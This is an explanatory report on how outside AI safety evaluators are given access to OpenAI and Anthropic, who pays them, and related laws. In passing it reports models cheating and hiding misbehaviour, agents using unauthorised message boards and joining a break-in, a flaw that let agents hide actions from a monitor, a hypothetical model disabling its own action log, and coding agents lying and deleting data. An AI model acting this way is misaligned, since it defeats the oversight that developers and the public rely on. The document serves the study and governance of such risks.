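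In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI invited METR in a month later, so METR did not lose its access over the finding. But METR had presented the finding partly as good news, arguing that since OpenAI had caught and reported this misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power.

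That reassurance depended on how much OpenAI knew and shared. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in OpenAI's training since May, and it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about them when METR published. Even an evaluator with no wish to please a lab could have made this mistake, because METR could judge only the incidents it had heard about.

These cases are encouraging, but they include only labs that kept working with METR. If a company could leave the risk report pilot silently, outsiders couldn't tell whether a harsh draft had driven it away. Labs also had good reason to keep METR in 2026 because they badly needed outsiders to vouch for them, and they might be less patient when that need is weaker.

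METR relies on the labs' cooperation for most of its model evaluations. It lists 15 going back to 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR could still test OpenAI's public models through the API, as any customer can. But it couldn't use the API to test internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

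## What Apollo Research and Transluce may publish about OpenAI

Readers of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had to trust METR's assurance that OpenAI had removed nothing else important. In November 2026 two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, agreed to work inside OpenAI and told readers in advance what OpenAI could remove from their reports. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for examining them. By early December neither had announced any findings, and Apollo was already arguing publicly with OpenAI about access.

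### From the September promises to the November terms

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" on September 12, in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. Taken literally, the promise would let an evaluator read the company's internal chat, question any employee and follow a lead into work that nobody had mentioned.

Ten days later OpenAI published a more cautious document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. She wanted assessors to test safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can support or refute. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model. Labs could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should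 test*.

OpenAI's older rules for outside testers were stricter. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, both the tester's work and the contract terms were confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI also reviewed publications for factual accuracy, which gave it a say in whether a finding was correct. The ban on publishing an unreleased model's outputs applied only if the model was still private on the proposed publication date.

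METR and Redwood Research worked under similar limits when they attacked OpenAI's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. They expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

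### Apollo's terms

Apollo is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for what Apollo calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). OpenAI has made four claims for them to test:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
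2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can examine relevant code and data, send prompts to checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), and study the results of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch's account, reports that this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

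This promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Almost everything about how a lab trains a model is intellectual property, so OpenAI could usually cite that as an acceptable reason for refusing. Apollo could suspect that OpenAI was hiding bad news, but usually couldn't prove it without seeing what OpenAI had withheld.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo must work on OpenAI's equipment and keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

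Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

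Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of a project. A newspaper would also want a second source, but it wouldn't need the company's agreement to print what the engineer said.

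The main improvement on the METR and Redwood exercise is that Apollo has the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can still remove evidence, but Apollo can tell readers that the report is incomplete.

### Where Transluce's terms differ

Transluce will study how well OpenAI tests whether its models deceive or manipulate people or cheat to earn rewards. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

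| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Whether models attempt subversion and whether monitors could detect it | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
| What OpenAI may ask to redact | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
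| Additional ban | Unconfirmed information from employees | All results about internal-only models |
| What readers may learn about the limits | Questions Apollo couldn't assess, the effect of redactions, and refusals to attest | Access that OpenAI granted or refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the public. Transluce can examine at least one of these models, including the reasoning it writes before answering, but can publish results only about released models. Labs often use their newest models internally for months before release. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had deceived its developers, it could report this only inside OpenAI. Transluce doesn't say whether it could publish the finding once OpenAI released the model.

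Transluce has a stronger guarantee than any Apollo has described about who will see its full report. An unredacted copy will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then the committee, or directly to the committee.

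The committee can question OpenAI's managers about a finding that is never published. But it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is a weaker check than a regulator. Transluce can't require the committee to publish anything.

### Conflicts, timing and pay

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and a period of "responsible disclosure" before publication. Cooling-off periods usually stop people who have seen a company's secrets from doing certain work elsewhere for a while. OpenAI has good reason to want them. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported in October, and an evaluator that works for several labs could accidentally leak a secret.

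But a long cooling-off period could hurt a small evaluator. If Larkfield, the invented firm with twelve employees, sent six people to OpenAI for four months and they then had to avoid rival labs for another six, half its staff would be unavailable to those labs for ten months. That would make Larkfield more dependent on OpenAI, even though the rule is meant to address conflicts of interest.

Under responsible disclosure, a practice from computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw before publishing. The delay makes sense for the hole that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitor, since attackers could have used it. It is harder to justify for a finding that training rewarded deception, which would help an attacker much less. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before release, but Transluce doesn't state how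 long OpenAI can take to review it.

Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. METR also takes no money from labs. Apollo does not object to fees in principle, but the press accounts of its terms do not mention one. The passages about Goodfire's work that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement do not mention a fee either.

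Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This policy covers employees who own OpenAI shares, but not Apollo's own commercial interest in selling a monitor that works with OpenAI's coding agent.

### An unwelcome finding, step by step

Suppose a model in training learns to switch off the log of its own actions when a task is going badly. Apollo finds this in 60 of 2,000 transcripts, or 3%. The run produced a million transcripts, so the model probably did it about 30,000 times. The reward records show that the model received higher rewards when it hid a failure than when it admitted one. An engineer knows that her team noticed the problem in September and left it alone to stay on schedule.

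If true, this would refute OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage subversion. But OpenAI could prevent Apollo from finding it by limiting access in advance, since Apollo would have no right to transcripts from other runs or from outside the agreed dates. Apollo could tell readers that it had not been able to examine those transcripts, but it wouldn't know what it had missed.

If Apollo got the transcripts, OpenAI could still withhold the reward records as intellectual property. Apollo could then show that the model switched off the log, but not that training had taught it to. The finding would be much weaker, because a model can behave badly for reasons unrelated to its rewards.

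The engineer may never speak to Apollo. If she isn't on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so she would expect her employer to find out. The three dismissals in October might make her more cautious. Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement, but if she never speaks to Apollo, it has nothing from her to report.

If she is on the list and tells Apollo about September, OpenAI can decline to attest to it. Apollo would then need independent proof, such as a dated note in the code. The best evidence would probably be in her team's Slack messages, which none of the assessors can read, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group. Without proof, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

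Next, OpenAI reviews the draft. It can't ask Apollo to delete the conclusion because it is embarrassing, but it can ask Apollo to redact the details of the reward system, the quotations from transcripts and the size of the run. Without the size of the run, readers would know that the model hid failures in 3% of the sample, but not that this probably meant 30,000 cases across the run.

OpenAI could also delay publication, since it has time to fix the problem and can dispute individual redactions, and it might release the model in the meantime. Transluce, at least, lists no term requiring OpenAI to postpone a launch until Transluce's report is published.

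In the worst case that still led to a published conclusion, readers would learn that training had encouraged one kind of subversion, that OpenAI had removed evidence about it, and that OpenAI had refused to confirm a related statement. They wouldn't learn how often it happened or that a team had known for months. This is still much more than the 2025 excerpts guaranteed, since they allowed OpenAI to refuse written approval for the whole publication.

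If OpenAI used the same model only internally, Transluce could publish nothing about it and would have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee to act. If OpenAI had already released the model, Transluce could report that OpenAI's tests had missed the behaviour, subject to redactions.

### What Apollo asked for

On September 29, Apollo had argued for "employee-equivalent access". It wrote that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development (Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)). Some of the worst risks may also arise while a lab uses a model internally. Others depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use and how staff respond to a warning.

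Apollo can study checkpoints and training data, and its four questions cover internal use, but it did not get an employee's freedom to look around and ask questions. That freedom matters most for judging procedures and norms. An approved employee can describe the official procedure, but colleagues who ignore it are more likely to admit it in a private message than in a formal conversation that Apollo has to record.

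Apollo itself called the agreement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and, according to UA.News, an ambitious first step. It may have decided that limited access now would help it negotiate for more later. But OpenAI will decide whether there is a second step, which gives it some control over how Apollo behaves during the pilot.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow in scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, Boise State Public Radio reported. She considers those conversations important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

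Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could approve members of some research teams, choose which staff they spoke to and set different terms for each assessor. Different terms are partly unavoidable, since Goodfire needs a model's activations and Transluce needs OpenAI's test results. But separate negotiations make it harder for an evaluator to insist on a right that another has already given up.

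OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that access should deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

OpenAI is mostly right that standards are lacking. AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its own conditions, was not written for months of work inside a lab. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a small pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, which he made when there were no standards either. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked credible assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet the promise.

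### Apollo's complaint in December

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to. According to Infobae, he said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's whole scope as part of a single model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented OpenAI's planned initial access. Chen said assessors had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

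Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The two sides may be describing different things. OpenAI had split the assessment into two stages, and Chen was defending the initial access, while Meinke was objecting to the scope of the whole assessment.

If Meinke's description is accurate, the limits would make most of OpenAI's claims impossible to check. If Apollo read 2,000 randomly chosen transcripts from one part of training and found no subversion, it could be 95% confident that the rate in that part was below about 0.15%, or 1,500 cases in a million. But it could conclude nothing from this about the rest of training, or about what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work. One example of subversion during internal use would refute OpenAI's third claim, but Apollo can't find one if it sees only training records.

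Nightingale similarly predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reported that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would damage OpenAI less than a refuted claim, so OpenAI has less reason to widen Apollo's access than it would if the public treated an untested claim as a failure.

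Meinke's complaint is also evidence that Apollo is willing to criticise a lab it depends on while the work is ongoing. Apollo could do this partly because its agreement let it discuss the limits publicly. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could not independently disclose redactions to their summary of the monitoring exercise.

Apollo's final report has no public release date. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027. It plans to follow them with a larger assessment early that year, but has not yet settled the details with OpenAI.

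## Accenture at Anthropic, and proposed rules on who pays evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is far larger than small organisations such as Apollo Research and Transluce. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company with about 799,000 employees, would place evaluators inside the lab. Anthropic pays for their work. Since December 2025 the two companies have also run a joint business group that helps other companies adopt Claude. Accenture can easily afford to lose an evaluation fee, so it is a useful test case for proposals to change who pays evaluators.

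### What Accenture agreed to do

Faculty, an AI company that Accenture acquired, leads the work. It will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers.

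Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's own post says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, but the press release Accenture issued with Anthropic says it is for AI safety. Under that broader description, Anthropic could count the salaries it already pays its own safety researchers. Press accounts of the deal don't give Accenture's fee.

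By mid-October METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay, had better terms than Accenture. Anthropic was developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only evaluators in the narrowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the two wider tiers, Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge. METR had the widest access, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

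### Two definitions of independence

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that frontier labs should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should never depend on its findings. Tom's Guide noted that the joint business group conflicts with the condition on other business. Some signatories have an interest in that condition because they run organisations that could compete with Accenture for the work. One of these organisations, Transluce, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

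Anthropic published its own criteria four weeks later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under these criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also wants them to have expertise, deep access and freedom to publish, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

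Larkfield, the invented firm with twelve employees, shows how much the two definitions differ. It earns 60% of its revenue from testing one lab's models, so it fails Anthropic's criteria if that lab is Anthropic. But it could meet the letter's condition, because testing is its only business with the lab. By contrast, Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic but has other significant business with the lab.

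The Next Web reported that Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and announced in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Anthropic applies its ban on equity to an evaluator's parent company, Hugging Face would violate it once the sale closes. The letter's ban on ownership by frontier labs might not exclude Hugging Face, since Nvidia is mainly a chip company.

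### What a large consultancy can afford to lose

Accenture has about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about $70 billion. If Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest, that would be $200 million a year, which is 0.3% of Accenture's revenue and 40 times Larkfield's. If Anthropic dropped either company after a harsh report, Accenture could move the evaluators to other clients, while Larkfield would have to lay people off.

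The joint business group may matter more than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. If each brings in Accenture's average revenue per employee, about $88,000 a year, they bring in about $2.6 billion together. Only part of their work will involve Claude, but a quarter of that revenue would be three times the hypothetical fee.

Suppose Faculty finds that Claude agents leak confidential data in one long task out of 200, while Accenture's consultants are installing those agents at a bank. Accenture has a strong reason to want the fault fixed, because the bank would blame Accenture for a leak, but less reason to want the bank to read about the fault in a public report. Accenture would have the same problem with OpenAI, since it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before Anthropic's, according to Constellation Research's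 *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both labs makes Accenture less likely to favour either, but an alarming report about AI agents in general would hurt both partnerships.

Accenture could keep the evaluators apart from the consultants. METR does something similar at Anthropic, where its other researchers can't see the embedded team's work. But Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, so at least one senior person would have a role in both groups.

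A client can also matter far more to the people who write the report than to their employer. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but was one of the Houston office's most important clients. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The letter's condition on other business would apply a similar rule to AI.

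### AEF-1 and its critics

The forum had already published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes clauses that forbid the AI system's provider from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers whether any evaluation staff also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

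Accenture could probably satisfy these clauses by disclosing the joint business group, since Anthropic doesn't control it. A Faculty evaluator could truthfully answer that she works only for Accenture. Larkfield might qualify too, unless a strict reader treated 60% of its revenue as financial control. Disclosure under AEF-1 would inform readers of these ties, but it wouldn't give Larkfield a second customer or separate Accenture's two businesses.

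Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues that several conflicts would get through:

- The staff question covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have recently left a lab or are negotiating to join one.
- The ban on control covers the company under examination but not its competitors.
- The disclosure rules are too lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues.
- The standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep its access.
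- Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He gives examples for some of these. One of the people on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the lab about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He cites METR's disclosures for this, so readers could learn about the talks even though the checklist missed them. He also cites Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI because of that stake.

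The gap in disclosure of recent jobs would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A rule like this wouldn't exclude former lab employees, and a field of a few hundred people can hardly do without them. The problem of future access is much harder, because a disclosure form can't show whether an evaluator hopes to be invited back.

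In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) had earlier criticised the forum's twelve members for their overlapping staff and their ties to the AI industry and its donors. People involved in the forum responded by sending him AEF-1, which led to the second post. The open letter concedes that far more work is needed and cites AEF-1 only as one example of the terms it refers to.

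### A fund paid for by the labs

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier labs to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that each company contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have come to between $10 million and $50 million for a top company in 2025. They also propose rotating assessors who work with a single lab and giving them a protected way to report interference.

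Anthropic also prefers pooled or government funding in the long run, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. But the proposed levy on capital spending might collect little from Anthropic, because labs that rent computing have less capital spending than labs that build data centres. If the levy also covered rent, Anthropic would owe another $7.5 million a year on the $1.25 billion a month it reportedly pays SpaceX.

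A fund would help Larkfield most. If it paid the $3 million that now comes from the lab, the lab could no longer punish a harsh report by cutting Larkfield's revenue. Larkfield would still depend on one payer, but that payer would have less to lose from unfavorable findings, provided the labs didn't control the fund's board. The rules for the board would matter a lot because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, supply the first money.

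The fund would not remove Accenture's conflict, because it would replace the fee but not the joint business group. The fund would have to refuse to send Accenture to Anthropic, and probably to OpenAI. The labs would also have to agree to let its assessors in, and if a lab could veto the fund's choices, it would still be choosing its evaluator.

### Assignment by a regulator

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner. National banks in the United States fund their regulator through fees, but the regulator hires the examiners and decides where they work. So an organization can pay for its own examination without gaining much influence, as long as someone else chooses the examiner. The researchers in Gujarat changed both payment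 and selection, paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random.

A regulator could solve the Accenture problem by sending Accenture only to labs with which it has no other business. It could also protect Larkfield, because a lab that disliked Larkfield's report couldn't replace the firm. But random assignment works best when there are many qualified examiners. Suppose only Larkfield and two other firms can test a model's knowledge of virology, and a regulator picks one at random for each of five labs. In 13% of years Larkfield would get no work. The regulator could avoid this by rotating the firms instead.

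The regulator could also misuse its power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. An administration that shared Sacks's view might never assign METR to a lab, and one that wanted to help a favoured lab could send it a lenient evaluator.

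### Licensed verifiers

Under several proposals, a government would license private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations, and the labs would hire them. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the verifiers would compete to certify that developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that supporters argue private experts understand AI better than legislators and can update technical standards faster. Fortune (2026) published an argument that one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a market for outside verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

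That market could help a startup like Larkfield find customers, but AI Frontiers objects that the developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier. If a state approves five verifiers and four of them would reject a lab's safeguards, the lab can hire the fifth. More competition wouldn't necessarily help, as the credit-rating agencies' experience with Fitch suggests. The state could revoke the lenient verifier's licence, but it would be hard to notice the leniency when nobody has agreed how safe a model must be.

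Accenture would find it easier than Larkfield to get a licence, since it has lawyers and compliance staff. The licence conditions would determine whether it could then verify Anthropic. A state could use them to ban verifiers from doing other business with the developer they verify, but that wouldn't make Larkfield less dependent on its largest customer.

### Insurance instead of a chosen auditor

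AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. A lab would have to insure against harm its models might cause, and the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $1 billion and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Its expected loss is $10 million, and it charges $12 million. If a hidden flaw in the lab's safeguards raises the chance to 3%, the expected loss is $30 million, and the insurer is unknowingly losing $18 million a year on average. Paying Larkfield $500,000 to look for such flaws would be a bargain, and Larkfield would then have a customer that wanted it to find them. The insurer would also have reason to worry about hiring Accenture, whose other business with Anthropic could make it slow to report a flaw.

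The lab would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that attracted labs by overlooking risks would eventually lose money on claims. The incentive to catch risks is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer whose losses are capped at $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a $100 billion one. The insurer could also keep Larkfield's findings private and raise the premium, so the public might learn less than it does from a system card.

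Koivula and Tlaie see insurance as a long-term addition to their fund. They warn that AI risks may be too widespread for the methods that work for car insurance, and that insuring AI needs clear laws on who is liable for harm. Where victims can't sue the lab, a dangerous model poses no financial risk to the insurer.

### How far to trust an audit

Miles Brundage launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from short audits of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information.

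An assurance level would make it harder to present a few days of testing as a full audit, whether Larkfield or Accenture did the work. But the levels measure confidence in an audit and don't determine who pays for it. The highest level may also suit large firms better, because Accenture can keep a team inside a lab for years, while Larkfield would have to commit half its staff to one customer to do the same.

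### What laws and pledges now require

None of the main American measures takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | The company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; audits from January 1, 2028 | Independent compliance audits with published summaries | The developer |
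| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Audits by licensed verifiers, which report to federal overseers | The developer, among licensed verifiers |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Certification by one of up to five approved verifiers, which helps a company in court | The developer, among approved verifiers |
| California SB 813 | Accounts conflict | Protection from some lawsuits for developers that meet an accredited body's standards | The developer, among accredited bodies |

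The Accord's signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to NPR. Its pledge of an "independent external auditor or evaluator" doesn't settle what counts as independent. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that evaluators' funding, access and reporting lines were all unresolved. Anthropic cited the Accord when it listed METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, so a company can apparently count evaluators that it pays or has other business with towards the pledge.

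Illinois' SB 315 is binding, but it applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must commission their own audits, which normally means paying for them. The law could bring Larkfield new work, but Larkfield would have to win it from the labs it audits.

AI Frontiers reports that California's SB 813 failed this session, although at least one press report said the governor signed it in September. Either way, the bill lets developers choose and pay the body that certifies them. Because certification brings protection from lawsuits, a lenient certifier is more valuable to a developer, and victims have less chance of correcting its mistakes in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Another California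 bill, AB 1405, proposed in 2025 that AI auditors enrol with the state. Enrolment could help exclude dishonest auditors, but developers would still choose among those enrolled.

MINT Research notes that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. This addresses the short testing windows that evaluators complain about. None of the American proposals to change who pays evaluators would fix that problem by itself.

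Illinois has until 2028 to decide how strictly to interpret independence. If it requires only that the audit fee not depend on the result, Accenture could audit Anthropic while their joint business group continues to sell Claude. If it adopts the open letter's condition on other business, Accenture would have to choose between auditing Anthropic and selling Claude through the joint group.

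## Selling to labs, to companies that deploy AI, or to governments

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and the common fund for evaluators is still a proposal, so a safety startup that wants paying customers other than labs has to find them itself. Apollo Research kept testing models for labs and added a monitoring product for companies that run AI agents. Vals AI measures how well models do professional work, which matters to businesses choosing a model. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked for the British government. Gray Swan has had labs, deployers and the British government as customers.

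### Apollo Research: lab work and Watcher

As a nonprofit, Apollo was funded mainly by donations, which a larger charity received on its behalf, according to Apollo Research. When it became a company in January 2026, it had to buy the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm, Apollo Research wrote. Otherwise, the investors would have got donor-funded work for free. Philanthropy still supports Apollo's governance work and some of its research, while a separate team builds Watcher.

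Apollo introduced Watcher in February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale. Apollo had seen coding agents lie to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), and people can't check every action once a company runs hundreds of agents. Watcher scores each action as the agent works. It lets the agent read files and make ordinary edits, but blocks actions such as leaking a password or publishing private code and explains why, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. The monitoring adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. Developers can install a free version themselves, and larger customers book a call.

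By November, Apollo Research was advertising that Watcher monitored trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing startups and multinationals. A few large customers could account for that volume, because agents use tokens quickly. If a session averages five million tokens, 5,000 engineers running four sessions each working day would produce about 400,000 sessions a month, or two trillion tokens. The token count also doesn't measure how much customers pay.

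Apollo also tests the labs' equivalents of Watcher. Before its work on OpenAI's Codex auto-review, it attacked auto mode, Anthropic's system for deciding whether Claude Code may take its next action, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. It is now moving from such attacks to embedded evaluations, like the four-month one it agreed with OpenAI in November. The lab work probably helps sell Watcher, since Apollo's home page advertises it alongside praise from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

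### Vals AI: scores for businesses choosing a model

Vals AI asks lawyers, bankers and other specialists what their work involves, turns their answers into test tasks and grades the results automatically. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published when it led the company's August funding round, says a legal test might ask a model to do legal research instead of passing the bar exam. Vals keeps its test questions private and replaces tests that have become too easy. In May it dropped a corporate finance test that no longer showed differences between models, and added a test on building spreadsheets.

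The $40 million round valued Vals at $400 million. Krishnan (2026), the chief executive, announced in *Series A* that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that the customer base had doubled, but gave neither the revenue nor the number of customers. Eightfold growth from $250,000, for example, would bring revenue to only $2 million, so the business could still be small.

It is also unclear whether any lab pays Vals. Krishnan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals' results in their model cards, and that some of the largest corporate users of AI rely on Vals to choose models, but he does not say who pays for what. If labs pay, Vals has the issuer-pays problem, and its investors' comparison with Moody's and S&P is awkward because S&P's ratings rose when it began charging the companies it rated.

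But a low score from Vals would harm a lab less than a failed safety test would. A bank that learns a model is poor at spreadsheets will buy a different one, and the lab can cite another benchmark on which its model does well. Vals has recently moved closer to safety by adding tests of models' hacking skills and their ability to speed up AI research, and a bad result on those could matter more.

### Pattern Labs and the government as a customer

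Governments publish what they pay, while labs almost never do. The table lists five contracts that Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, gave to outside organisations. The last column shows the time between the bid deadline and the start of work.

| Supplier | Start or award | Value | Length | Wait after bids closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | February 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | 12 weeks | Direct award |
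| Gray Swan | June 2024 | £440,000 | 4 months | 7 weeks |
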